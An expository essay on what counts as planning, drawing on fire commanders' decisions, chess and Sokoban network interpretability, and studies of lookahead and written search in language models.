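Deliberation clearly improves expert decisions when there is time for it, but this fits the model's third variant. The commander on the overpass also improved on his first idea, by imagining what the harness would do to the woman's back. The chess results are evidence against the stronger claim that an expert's first idea is normally good enough, at least for hard problems. They are weaker evidence of how often experts act on their first idea anyway, because a chess player with five minutes to spare has good reason to keep looking.

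### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, worked with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agree that intuition is reliable only when the environment contains cues that indicate what is going on or what will happen, and the person has had enough practice to learn them. Fire commanders can meet both conditions because they see many fires, and burning buildings usually give some warning before they collapse. A trader's hunch deserves less trust, however long the trader has been in the job, because share prices give no comparable warning.

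People can't tell whether an intuition comes from skill by how it feels, because a baseless hunch can feel just as certain. Experts can also be good at one part of their job and poor at another. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding on its structural supports, a situation that nothing in their experience had prepared them for.

Under these conditions, it is safe to act without working out the consequences. Like a policy computed in advance, recognition depends on the world staying much as it was during learning. But whether a decision is reliable is separate from whether it was planned. A trader who carefully simulates several courses of action with a worthless theory of the market is still planning, though badly.

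### Dreyfus on fluent experts

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further than Klein in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, which describes five stages of skill. Novices follow rules and competent performers deliberately choose a plan, but experts doing ordinary tasks usually see what to do without deliberating. On this view, a fluent driver or chess player isn't running through rules or options too quickly to notice.

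The fluent expert, like Pengi, challenges theories that centre on planning but not the search requirement. A defender of the requirement can accept that such an expert isn't planning, just as Pengi's designers agreed that Pengi didn't plan.

Chassy and colleagues tested another part of the Dreyfuses' view, that experts grasp a situation as a whole without first picking out its parts. They showed 63 strong chess players, including some of the world's best, a series of positions for five seconds each and asked who was winning and by how much. The better players judged more accurately, so experts do understand a lot at a glance. But on a seven-point scale, the average error was 1.50 points for positions with many pieces and 1.31 for those with few. Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence that players build their understanding from smaller patterns, as chunking and template theory propose.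 The difference is small, though, and the Dreyfuses could reply that a crowded board is harder to take in as a whole.

One philosophical reply is that an action can be both automatic and intelligent. *Unconscious Intelligence in the Skilled Control of Expert Action* (2023) defends this view, drawing on a theory of unconscious thinking. If this view is right, experts may deliberate without noticing it. A defender of the search requirement who takes "explicit" to cover internal states could then suggest that fire commanders compare options unconsciously, but would need evidence for this. Otherwise, the requirement could never be shown to be false, since anyone could explain away a missing comparison as an unconscious one.

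### Which of the variants is planning?

Taking the commanders' reports at face value, the variants meet different parts of the search requirement.

| What the commander does | Imagines the result of an action | Considers a second action |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the situation and acts | No | No |
| Works out what is happening, then acts | Not necessarily | No |
| Imagines one action and accepts it | Yes | No |
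| Imagines one action, drops it and tries another | Yes | Yes |

The commander on the overpass meets the requirement, even though Klein and colleagues use him as an example of deciding without comparing options. They mean that he never ranked one option against another, but search doesn't require such ranking, since the block-puzzle searcher never ranks finished plans either.

Another of their cases is a better counterexample. A driver lay unconscious in a crashed car whose doors wouldn't open, and firefighters were shouting for a hydraulic tool to pry the metal apart. The commander noticed that the roof supports had been severed, and realised that his crew could push the roof off and lift the driver out. He pictured the angle at which they would move the driver and where they would support his back. After running through the whole rescue in his head at least twice and finding no problem,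 he ordered it, and it worked.

Like the chess player with the familiar checkmate, this commander simulated only one course of action. The search requirement implies that he didn't plan his rescue, while the commander on the overpass did. Yet both used the same method, and the main difference was that one had a better first idea. A defender of the requirement could relax it so that a planner only has to be ready to try something else if the first idea fails. That would be sensible, but it gives up the claim that planning involves comparing several futures.

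There is a good case for counting the third variant as planning whether or not the first idea succeeds. It is harder to say whether the other two variants should be excluded. The reason for excluding them is that a commander who imagines an action can discover a problem with it before anyone gets hurt, while one who acts on recognition alone will discover the problem only if it changes how the situation looks to him. This difference explains why commanders switch to imagining an action when a situation doesn't quite match what they know.

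However, the difference is partly a matter of practice. After ten similar crashes, the commander who pushed the roof off might do it without picturing anything. He would still know why it works and could probably explain it, but he would no longer need to work through it each time.

At a chemical plant fire, a commander had his crew spray the storage tanks with water until they were cool enough not to explode, then turn the water off and smother the fire with foam, because using both together would have diluted the foam. If he simply recognised this as the thing to do, then under a rule that counts only simulation as planning, he didn't plan it, but a less experienced officer who chose the same two steps by imagining the diluted foam did plan them. That rule is principled if "planning" means working out consequences at the moment of choice, but it doesn't reliably identify who has a well-organised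 course of action and understands the reasons for it.

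## Lookahead inside neural networks that run no search program

Fire commanders can report only what they were aware of, and may misremember it. Researchers who study a neural network can record every number it computes between input and output, and change any of them to see what happens. They have used this access to test whether networks look ahead without being given a search program. If some do, the search requirement may cover many more systems than the classical programs that inspired it.

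### Chess with the search moved into training

A network can learn from the results of a search without carrying one out. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such a network could play chess, using 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. For the positions in these games, the chess program Stockfish spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. Labelling the resulting 15.3 billion moves would take a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

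They then trained networks to predict the label from the position and the move alone. The largest network scores each legal move, and the system plays the highest-scoring one without generating any of the positions that might follow.

In fast games on Lichess, this system reached a rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It found the whole winning sequence in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

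Search at decision time still improves play considerably. In the researchers' tournament, Stockfish finished about 410 points above the network trained on its evaluations. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that combines a network with search, scored 2292 when it played its network's first choice and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations before each move. Ruoss and colleagues note that newer Leela networks of about the same size play better than theirs without search and need less computation.

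Ruoss and colleagues conclude that training distilled an approximation of Stockfish's search into their network. In that sense the search took place in training, much as Schoppers's planner worked out a robot's responses in advance. This explains where the skill came from but not how the network handles a position it has never seen. The network may have learned a huge collection of shortcuts, or a compressed kind of search that runs from layer to layer. Networks with 8 or 16 layers solved many more puzzles than networks with 2 or 4 layers and the same number of adjustable values. This would be consistent with each layer adding a step of lookahead, but extra layers could also help a network recognise more complicated patterns.

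The network has one weakness that looks like the lack of a plan. When several moves all seem certain to win, it scores them equally, so it may start one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes let the opponent draw. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move in such positions. But the weakness came partly from the labels, which counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took. A discount like the one in Dyna, which makes later rewards count for less, would have given quicker checkmates higher scores.

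The system clearly meets most of the search requirement, since it compares alternatives at decision time and acts on the result. It is unclear whether it simulates anything, and this can't be determined from its moves.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers look for lookahead in two ways. The first is *probing*, which reads information from a network's activations. Suppose they want to know whether a chess network represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply. They record its activations in thousands of positions and train a small, separate model, the probe, to predict that move from the activations alone. If the probe can predict the move in new positions, the activations contain information about it. They also train a probe on a network with random weights, to check that the probe isn't working out the move by itself.

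A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so researchers also use *causal intervention*, in which they change some activations and observe the effect on the output. They can set activations to zero, shift them in a chosen direction (*steering*), or replace them with activations from a different input (*activation patching*). If changing the representation of a future move changes the move the network chooses now, the network was using that representation.

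### Leela's third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used both methods on Leela. They switched off its search program and studied only the network, which chooses a move in one forward pass through 15 layers. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, because such puzzles were the most likely to need lookahead.

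In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. To test whether Leela uses the third ply when choosing the first, the researchers altered the board slightly so that the knight move was no longer best. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered board. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for h4, where the rook would land two plies later, had a large effect.

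The same thing happened across the puzzles. Swapping the tenth-layer activations for the third ply's destination square lowered the probability of the right move, on average, by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Swapping those for the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered it by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the third ply's destination back to the first's. When they cut this one link, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, the effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. Other components follow the paths of knights, bishops or rooks, and seem to compute what a piece will attack from a square it hasn't reached yet. A probe identified the third ply correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on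 a random network.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents a future move and that the representation affects its choice. The evidence comes only from difficult puzzles, so it doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The researchers also note that they followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the earlier tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Both affected Leela's choice in some kinds of puzzle, although a probe could barely detect the seventh. Cruz then collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about a half. Disturbing the square of B's first ply made Leela more likely to choose A, as expected, and disturbing the square of B's third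 ply often did too.

Leela's choice depends on the futures of two different lines, which is good evidence that it considers alternatives but weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all its moves must add up to 100%, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely. Leela may score each line separately and choose the one with the highest score. That would still rank the lines, but much more simply than a search program does when it carries values back up a tree.

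The role of the opponent's replies is also unclear. When a reply went to a square of its own, disturbing that square had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice, even though probes found some information about the reply. A chess search program has to consider replies, because a good move must work against the best of them. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

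### Solutions that Leela finds and then discards

Under the search requirement, the choice must also depend on the comparison. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where Leela looks ahead correctly but then plays a different move. They read off Leela's preferred move after every layer by sending that layer's activations directly to the part of the network that picks moves. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but no longer did by the final layer.

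The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Lookahead seemed to work normally. The third ply still mattered, and a probe could identify it up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Almost half the winning lines ended in checkmate, but 87% involved sacrificing a piece or pawn, and in most cases Leela made a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last few layers favour safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but it no longer solved 129 others.

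Lookahead does influence Leela in these positions, because cutting the link that Jenner and colleagues identified makes the right move even less likely. But a general preference for safety outweighs this influence. The language models that Chen and colleagues studied behaved similarly when they wrote out several moves of four-in-a-row but then chose a move by looking less far ahead.

A human chess player may also work out a winning sacrifice, lose confidence and play a safe move. We would naturally say that the player planned the sacrifice but didn't carry it out. If so, the move played may have to depend on the lookahead for the player to be acting on a plan, but not for the lookahead to count as planning, at least when it is the kind of lookahead that normally guides the choice.

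### Routes in a Sokoban network

The best evidence of comparison comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible, for example by leaving a box permanently stuck in a corner.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network that plays such games without a built-in planning algorithm. The network repeats the same calculations several times before each move and keeps a memory from one move to the next. Its designers expected it to learn to plan through ordinary trial-and-error training.

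Extra time to compute helps this kind of network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's solve rate rises by 4.7% when it can process the first board ten times before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of eight extra steps of computation appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones. The network also learned to pause for a few steps before acting. A system that only looked up a stored response would gain nothing from waiting, but the benefit doesn't show what the network computes in that time.

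Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to test whether a network's internal activations predict the player's later moves. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from where. Each prediction used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

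The predictions usually join into routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The researchers could then watch the routes change while the network was computing. In one level, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it reassigned a box to a different target. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. The researchers could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different plan by altering these representations.

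Bush and colleagues' evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of selected examples like these. Taufeeque and colleagues explained much of the mechanism. They found that the network stores its routes in particular *channels*, which are grids of numbers with one number per square. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active at the box's square and the one below it, and a "right" channel is active at the next two squares.

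The network builds a route like this in small steps:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends each route by one square in the same direction, or turns if it can't go straight on.
3. At a wall or other obstacle it adds a negative value, which spreads back along the route and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes conflict, the more strongly active one suppresses the other.

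The network holds routes in 59 of its 96 channels. Wiping the memory of these channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. When the researchers changed the channels for box and player movements, the network took a different action that they had chosen 88% of the time. By strengthening the connections that extend routes, they also got the network to solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 levels. They found the same kinds of channel and connection in four other networks they trained.

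This network meets all five parts of the search requirement fairly well. During play, it computes where each push would move a box, represents several routes, drops those that fail, and acts on the ones that remain. Comparison is the weakest point. Dropping blocked routes is justified, but when two open routes conflict, nobody has shown that the one with the stronger activation is the better plan. The conditions were also favourable, because the network's layout mirrors the board and it can repeat its calculations as many times as time allows.

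### Words that language models choose in advance

A language model can also prepare for something it will write later, which Hanna and Ameisen call *latent planning*. Their definition requires both *forward planning*, in which a representation leads to the later word, and *backward planning*, in which it also shapes the text before that word. The second requirement rules out many cases of mere anticipation. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't shape the text in between.

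The best-known example is Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet about the carrot, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2025. As Maar and colleagues describe the experiment, suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words before it, from "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". When the researchers inserted "green", which doesn't rhyme, Claude wrote that instead. Maar and colleagues object that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one language model that outsiders can't examine.

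Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the upcoming noun required "an", the largest model wrote "an" more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". The middle sizes often failed, but amplifying their weak representations of the noun made them much more likely to write "an".

The results on couplets were mixed. The researchers suppressed one rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified another. The largest language model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its normal rhymes. This is evidence of forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme made that rhyme no easier to produce than the original words did, so the researchers found little backward planning over a whole line.

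Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about a wider range of language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered on a single token near the end of the first line. Given a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Steering also changed whether the models wrote "a" or "an" before the answer to a question.

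The disagreement may come from how the two tests treated the first line. Maar and colleagues removed it, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept it, so a language model could take the rhyme directly from it. Both results could be right, because the second line can make a rhyme slightly more likely than chance and still have little effect on which rhyme the model chooses when the first line is present.

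Nainani and colleagues applied similar conditions to computer code, using 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified the model as planning in 13 tasks and improvising in 11, and couldn't assign the other 36 to either group. In one task, the program had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. After the name of the list, the model wrote a comma, which left room to specify the second item with a "1". When the researchers suppressed the representation of that "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

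In a related case, an earlier version of Gemma-2-2B, not yet trained to follow instructions, had two competing plans for a task that required the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. It represented both the "2" from this formula and a minus sign from a wrong one, and it wrote the wrong formula. Suppressing the representation of the minus sign led it to write the right formula.

Language models sometimes represent two possible goals at once, as Claude did with "rabbit" and "habit". But none of these experiments shows that a model works out where each goal would lead and chooses on that basis. It may just write whichever word is more strongly associated with the text so far. Representing "accountant" early enough to write "an" is useful preparation, but "simulation" seems too strong a word for it, because the model is representing a word it will write, not the result of writing it.

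### How far one forward pass can reach

Rhymes and articles require little reasoning about what leads to what. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a task that requires more. Several paths of equal length start from one point. The network receives a list of the links and the name of an end point, and has to name the first step towards it. For example, if one path runs through A and B to C, and another through D and E to F, the right first step towards F is D. Nothing about D itself shows this, so the network has to follow the links. It has to do so within a single forward pass, without writing anything down.

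Xu and colleagues tested whether a network can learn how to do this when the only feedback in training is whether its final answer was right. They trained each network on paths of a single length, so that it couldn't learn from easier problems first. A tiny network learned to handle paths of three steps, and the vastly larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to handle five. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it handled seven steps after seeing some solved examples. Newer language models may handle longer paths.

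Language models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet some that had learned the method on shorter paths could use it on paths of up to eight steps. Discovering the method is therefore harder than using it. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks trained on a mixture of short and long paths became almost perfect on paths of 15 steps or more. Kambhampati's argument that a fixed amount of computation per token rules out principled reasoning thus seems too strong for this task. The fixed amount limits how many steps a network can perform in one forward pass, but the limit is well above one.

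In the tiny network, the researchers could see that successful versions mostly concentrated on the links along the correct path and followed them backwards from the goal. This is efficient because only one link leads back from F, one from E, and so on, so a network that starts at the goal never has to choose. It doesn't need to consider or compare alternatives, even though the task was designed to require planning. The method resembles Newell and Simon's algebra procedure, which also goes straight to the answer in a search tree with one branch. Nobody has shown that the larger language models use the same method.

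### Comparison and the three readings of "explicit"

All these systems do their work at decision time, but they meet the other parts of the search requirement to very different degrees.

| System | Simulation | Alternatives | Comparison | Choice depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' chess network | Not shown | Yes, single moves | Yes | Yes |
| Leela without its search program | Yes, in hard puzzles | Yes, at least two lines | Weak evidence | Usually |
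| Sokoban network | Yes, push by push | Yes, several routes | Yes, though perhaps not by value | Yes |
| Language models writing couplets or code | Not shown | Sometimes two words | Not shown | No comparison shown |
| Tiny network on branching paths | Yes, backwards from the goal | Apparently not | Apparently not | No comparison shown |

None of these systems writes out its lookahead, so all of them fail on the written reading of "explicit". The procedural reading oddly fits best the chess system with the least evidence of lookahead. Ruoss and colleagues' system is the only one with a separate routine that lists options and compares them, an ordinary program that has the network score every legal move. The Sokoban network has no such routine, because it builds its routes with the same calculations that do everything else. A defender could reply that those repeated calculations are a search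 procedure produced by training, but then the procedural and internal readings are hard to tell apart.

The internal reading fits the evidence best. On this reading, the Sokoban network is a planner because of what it does with its routes, and Leela is a probable but unproven case. The reading also answers an easy objection to the search requirement, since a system can evidently search without running a search program. But a defender who adopts it can't decide whether a network plans just from the lack of a built-in search routine or from how well the network plays.

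The missing experiment for language models would present a model with two options and identify what it predicts will follow from each. Researchers would then change one of those predictions without changing the option itself, and see whether the model's choice switches. Cruz came close to this with Leela by disturbing the third ply of one line and observing the first ply of the other. The couplet experiments suppress "rabbit" itself, not anything that would follow from choosing it.

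## Written reasoning with backtracking in language models

One forward pass can follow a path of only a few steps, but a language model doesn't have to answer after a single pass. It can write down an idea, read it on later passes, find a fault and try something else. Many reasoning traces look like searches written out in words. If they are searches, some language models plan even when "explicit" is taken to mean written out, a standard the chess and Sokoban networks did not meet.

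### Kambhampati's case against language models as planners

The best-known critic of this idea is Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the two designers of PRIAR. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what language models do as *approximate retrieval*. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model builds a likely continuation word by word, so it mixes pieces of many texts and may reproduce none of them correctly. The result can look like a new plan even though nothing has checked that it works.

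Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, give several reasons for this view. One is that a language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question. It will output yes or no just as quickly when asked whether a statement follows from a set of axioms, although no procedure can settle every question of this kind.

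Renaming the objects and actions in a puzzle can test whether a language model retrieves its plans. If it does, correct plans should be harder to find under the new names. GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 blocks puzzles with the usual names and one of the 600 after renaming.

Language models were also bad at checking answers. In graph colouring, where no two linked points may share a colour, GPT-4 was no better at recognising a correct solution than at producing one. Its accuracy fell when it criticised and revised its own answers, because it sometimes failed to recognise a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

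Kambhampati and colleagues accept that language models contain a lot of knowledge about planning, such as what an action requires and which steps usually go together. They deny that the models can reliably assemble this knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with each other. Such interference is easy to miss in a plan that nobody intends to carry out as written, such as a wedding plan.

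They therefore recommend a loop called LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes a plan, outside programs check it, and their criticisms go back to the language model for another attempt. If the checkers are reliable, every plan that passes is correct, but the loop finds a plan only if the language model eventually proposes one that passes. In Newell and Simon's terms, the language model is the generator and the checker is the test, so the loop searches even if the language model does not.

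Kambhampati's standard differs slightly from the search requirement. He writes that principled reasoning "often involves" hard search, but his main demand is that a system be able to establish that a guess is correct. A system could meet that standard with the table-first method for blocks, which never compares two plans, as long as it could show that the method always works.

#### Two revisions for reasoning models

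OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote a long hidden trace before each answer. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) found that it solved nearly all the ordinary blocks puzzles and about half of the disguised ones. They called it an "approximate reasoner" and thought it was fundamentally different from earlier language models. OpenAI had published few details, but they guessed that the difference came from reinforcement learning, which would have taught o1 to choose useful reasoning steps much as it taught the Go program AlphaGo to choose moves.

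They still wanted something outside the model to check its plans. When they gave the preview version of o1 100 block-stacking problems that had no solution, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full, impossible plan for 54.

Kambhampati became more sceptical again after DeepSeek explained how it had trained its reasoning model R1. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) point out that R1 is built like any other language model and produces its "thinking" tokens in the same way as its other tokens. In training, it writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. On their account, this gradually moves the checker's knowledge into the model that generates the answers, "compiling reasoning into retrieval". They call the resulting models "better generators", but concede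 that it is unsettled whether they have moved beyond retrieval.

Like Ruoss and colleagues' explanation of their chess network, this account leaves open what the system does with a new problem. Training could, for example, give a generator the habit of searching in writing.

### How text can carry out a search

Countdown is a number puzzle that researchers often use to study this. The player combines a few numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, a trace might contain the following steps:

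1. Try 25 × 4 = 100, which leaves 100, 30 and 3.
2. Try 100 − 30 = 70, which leaves 70 and 3.
3. Neither 70 + 3 nor 70 − 3 is 32, and multiplying or dividing doesn't help. Go back to 25, 30, 3 and 4.
4. Try 30 − 25 = 5, which leaves 5, 3 and 4.
5. Try 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves 8 and 4.
6. 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target.

In each line, the model proposes an action and records the resulting state. In the third, it also evaluates that state and returns to an earlier one. The text serves as the memory that a search program would keep in a list, and the network only has to produce the next line from the text so far.

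Writing also weakens the argument from speed, because a model can use more tokens, and therefore more time, on a harder problem even though the time per token stays constant. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that written steps change the prompt, so the network is no longer answering the original question. That is true of the network alone, but the system that solves the puzzle is the network together with its text, and people who work out a route on paper are still planning it.

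In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to write out searches with backtracking. They ran 12 simple search programs on Countdown puzzles with four numbers and turned 500,000 of the searches into text, including dead ends. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a second model of the same design on a correct solution to every puzzle, without any searching. The model trained on searches solved 51% of new puzzles, and the one trained on solutions solved 26%.

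The search programs did slightly better on average than the network that imitated them, but they had exact arithmetic built in. The network had to work out the result of every step itself, and made about two arithmetic errors per trace. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another, but no single program accounted for its behaviour. With further training, it solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved puzzles.

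A written search depends on simulating the effects of actions correctly, and older general-purpose language models did this poorly. In *What's the Plan? Evaluating and Developing Planning-Aware Techniques for Language Models*, Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor (2024) gave seven of these models a starting state and a list of actions and asked for the final state. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, was right 69% of the time. Success fell by an average of 80% when the list grew from one action to seven. Some answers put an object in two places at once, and others ignored an action.

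### Backtracking before and after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's R1 often reconsiders earlier steps in its written reasoning, although nobody trained it to imitate a search program. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied where such behaviour comes from in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

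The researchers used another language model to count four habits in the traces: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four before the training, and its accuracy rose as checking and backtracking became more common. Llama did little checking or backtracking at any stage. This makes sense, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something a language model already does some of the time.

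They then gave Llama examples of the missing habits before reinforcement learning. Examples with backtracking allowed it to match Qwen, and examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Empty traces, and traces padded to the same length with placeholder text, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so more tokens alone were not enough.

These results are good evidence that backtracking helps a language model learn Countdown. The researchers call the habits necessary, meaning only that a model needs them to improve through this training, and they tested just two small language models on one kind of puzzle.

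At first, Qwen commented on its failed attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Late in its training, it just wrote one attempt after another until one was right, without evaluating them in the text. It must still have been distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, since it stopped at the right one, but it no longer wrote out the comparison. On a strict version of the written reading, Qwen met the search requirement less well as it got better at the puzzle.

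### What a trace can and cannot reveal

Counting the backtracking in a model's written reasoning shows that the reasoning has the form of a search, but not whether it covers the possibilities systematically or whether the model's answer depends on it.

In Stream of Search, the answer depends on the trace partly by design, because the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if a correct path appeared anywhere in the trace. Most reasoning models write a separate answer after the trace, and that answer might not depend on it. Even researchers who train models on search traces don't assume that the network has learned to search. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a Countdown model trained on traces from a version of A*, with a special word for backtracking, and explicitly leaves open whether the model runs A* internally or stores alternative states.

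### Wandering instead of searching

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, define a systematic exploration by three conditions: every step is legal, the exploration reaches a goal, and it contains no superfluous states. They found many violations in the traces of reasoning models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. In a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to an attempt that makes 19. Another model alternated between two failed ideas 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

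They also asked six language models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items that included duplicates. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the number of orderings grew, though the decline came later for larger models.

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why such faults can go unnoticed. Suppose a problem is a tree of two-way choices, d levels deep, with m solutions among its end points. At each choice, a careless searcher has some probability of overlooking one of the two branches, and q is the probability that it doesn't. If it has plenty of time, its chance of finding a solution is

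1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

A searcher that overlooks a branch 5% of the time (q = 0.95) almost always succeeds on a problem with ten levels and ten solutions. With 50 levels, it succeeds 57% of the time if there are ten solutions and only 8% of the time if there is one. A test that uses short problems with many solutions would miss the fault. The formula assumes the searcher overlooks each solution independently, so it overestimates the chance of success when several solutions lie on the same branch.

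Later work found that language models' reasoning traces can differ from what the models do. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploring in 92% of their traces. But how strongly a trace favoured exploring did not correlate with how rare or novel the next choice was, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground that choice covered.

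Unsystematic search still counts as search. Walksat also searched unsystematically, by making random changes, and it beat Graphplan on a large blocks problem. Lu and colleagues' definition is stricter than it should be. Because it requires reaching a goal, a program that checked every possibility and correctly concluded that no plan exists would fail it. Their results show that the language models they tested searched poorly on large problems, but a system can search poorly and still meet the search requirement.

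### Training on traces from the wrong maze

An experiment on dependence poses a more serious challenge. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace from A* and a correct path. The traces followed a format that Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) had used in *Beyond A\** to teach networks to search. Each entry records that A* has added a square to its list or finished with one, and gives the square's distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal.

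This format let the researchers check each trace exactly, which nobody can do with ordinary prose. A program replayed the entries and rejected the trace if it entered a wall, closed a square that wasn't on the list, or led to a different path from the network's answer.

They then trained other networks on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the search trace from a different maze. One type of maze had corridors without loops, and the other had irregular walls that allowed loops. They also tested the networks on open caves, which none had seen in training.

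| Training | Solved on its own type of maze | Solved in unfamiliar caves | Valid traces among its solved mazes of its own type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors, no traces | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Corridors, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Corridors, swapped traces | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Irregular walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Irregular walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

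The networks trained on swapped traces solved more mazes than those trained on correct traces, but they never wrote a valid search, so they can't have found their paths by searching in the text. The text still helped them, since the network trained without traces solved only 10% of the corridor mazes. Writing may give a network extra forward passes in which to work on the maze, though the experiment doesn't show what happens in those passes.

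Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths didn't strengthen the link between valid traces and correct answers. The network trained on correct traces for mazes with irregular walls went from solving 56% of such mazes to 89%, while its share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. One possible remedy is to reward the search as well as the answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for logic problems that takes its reward signals from A\* itself.

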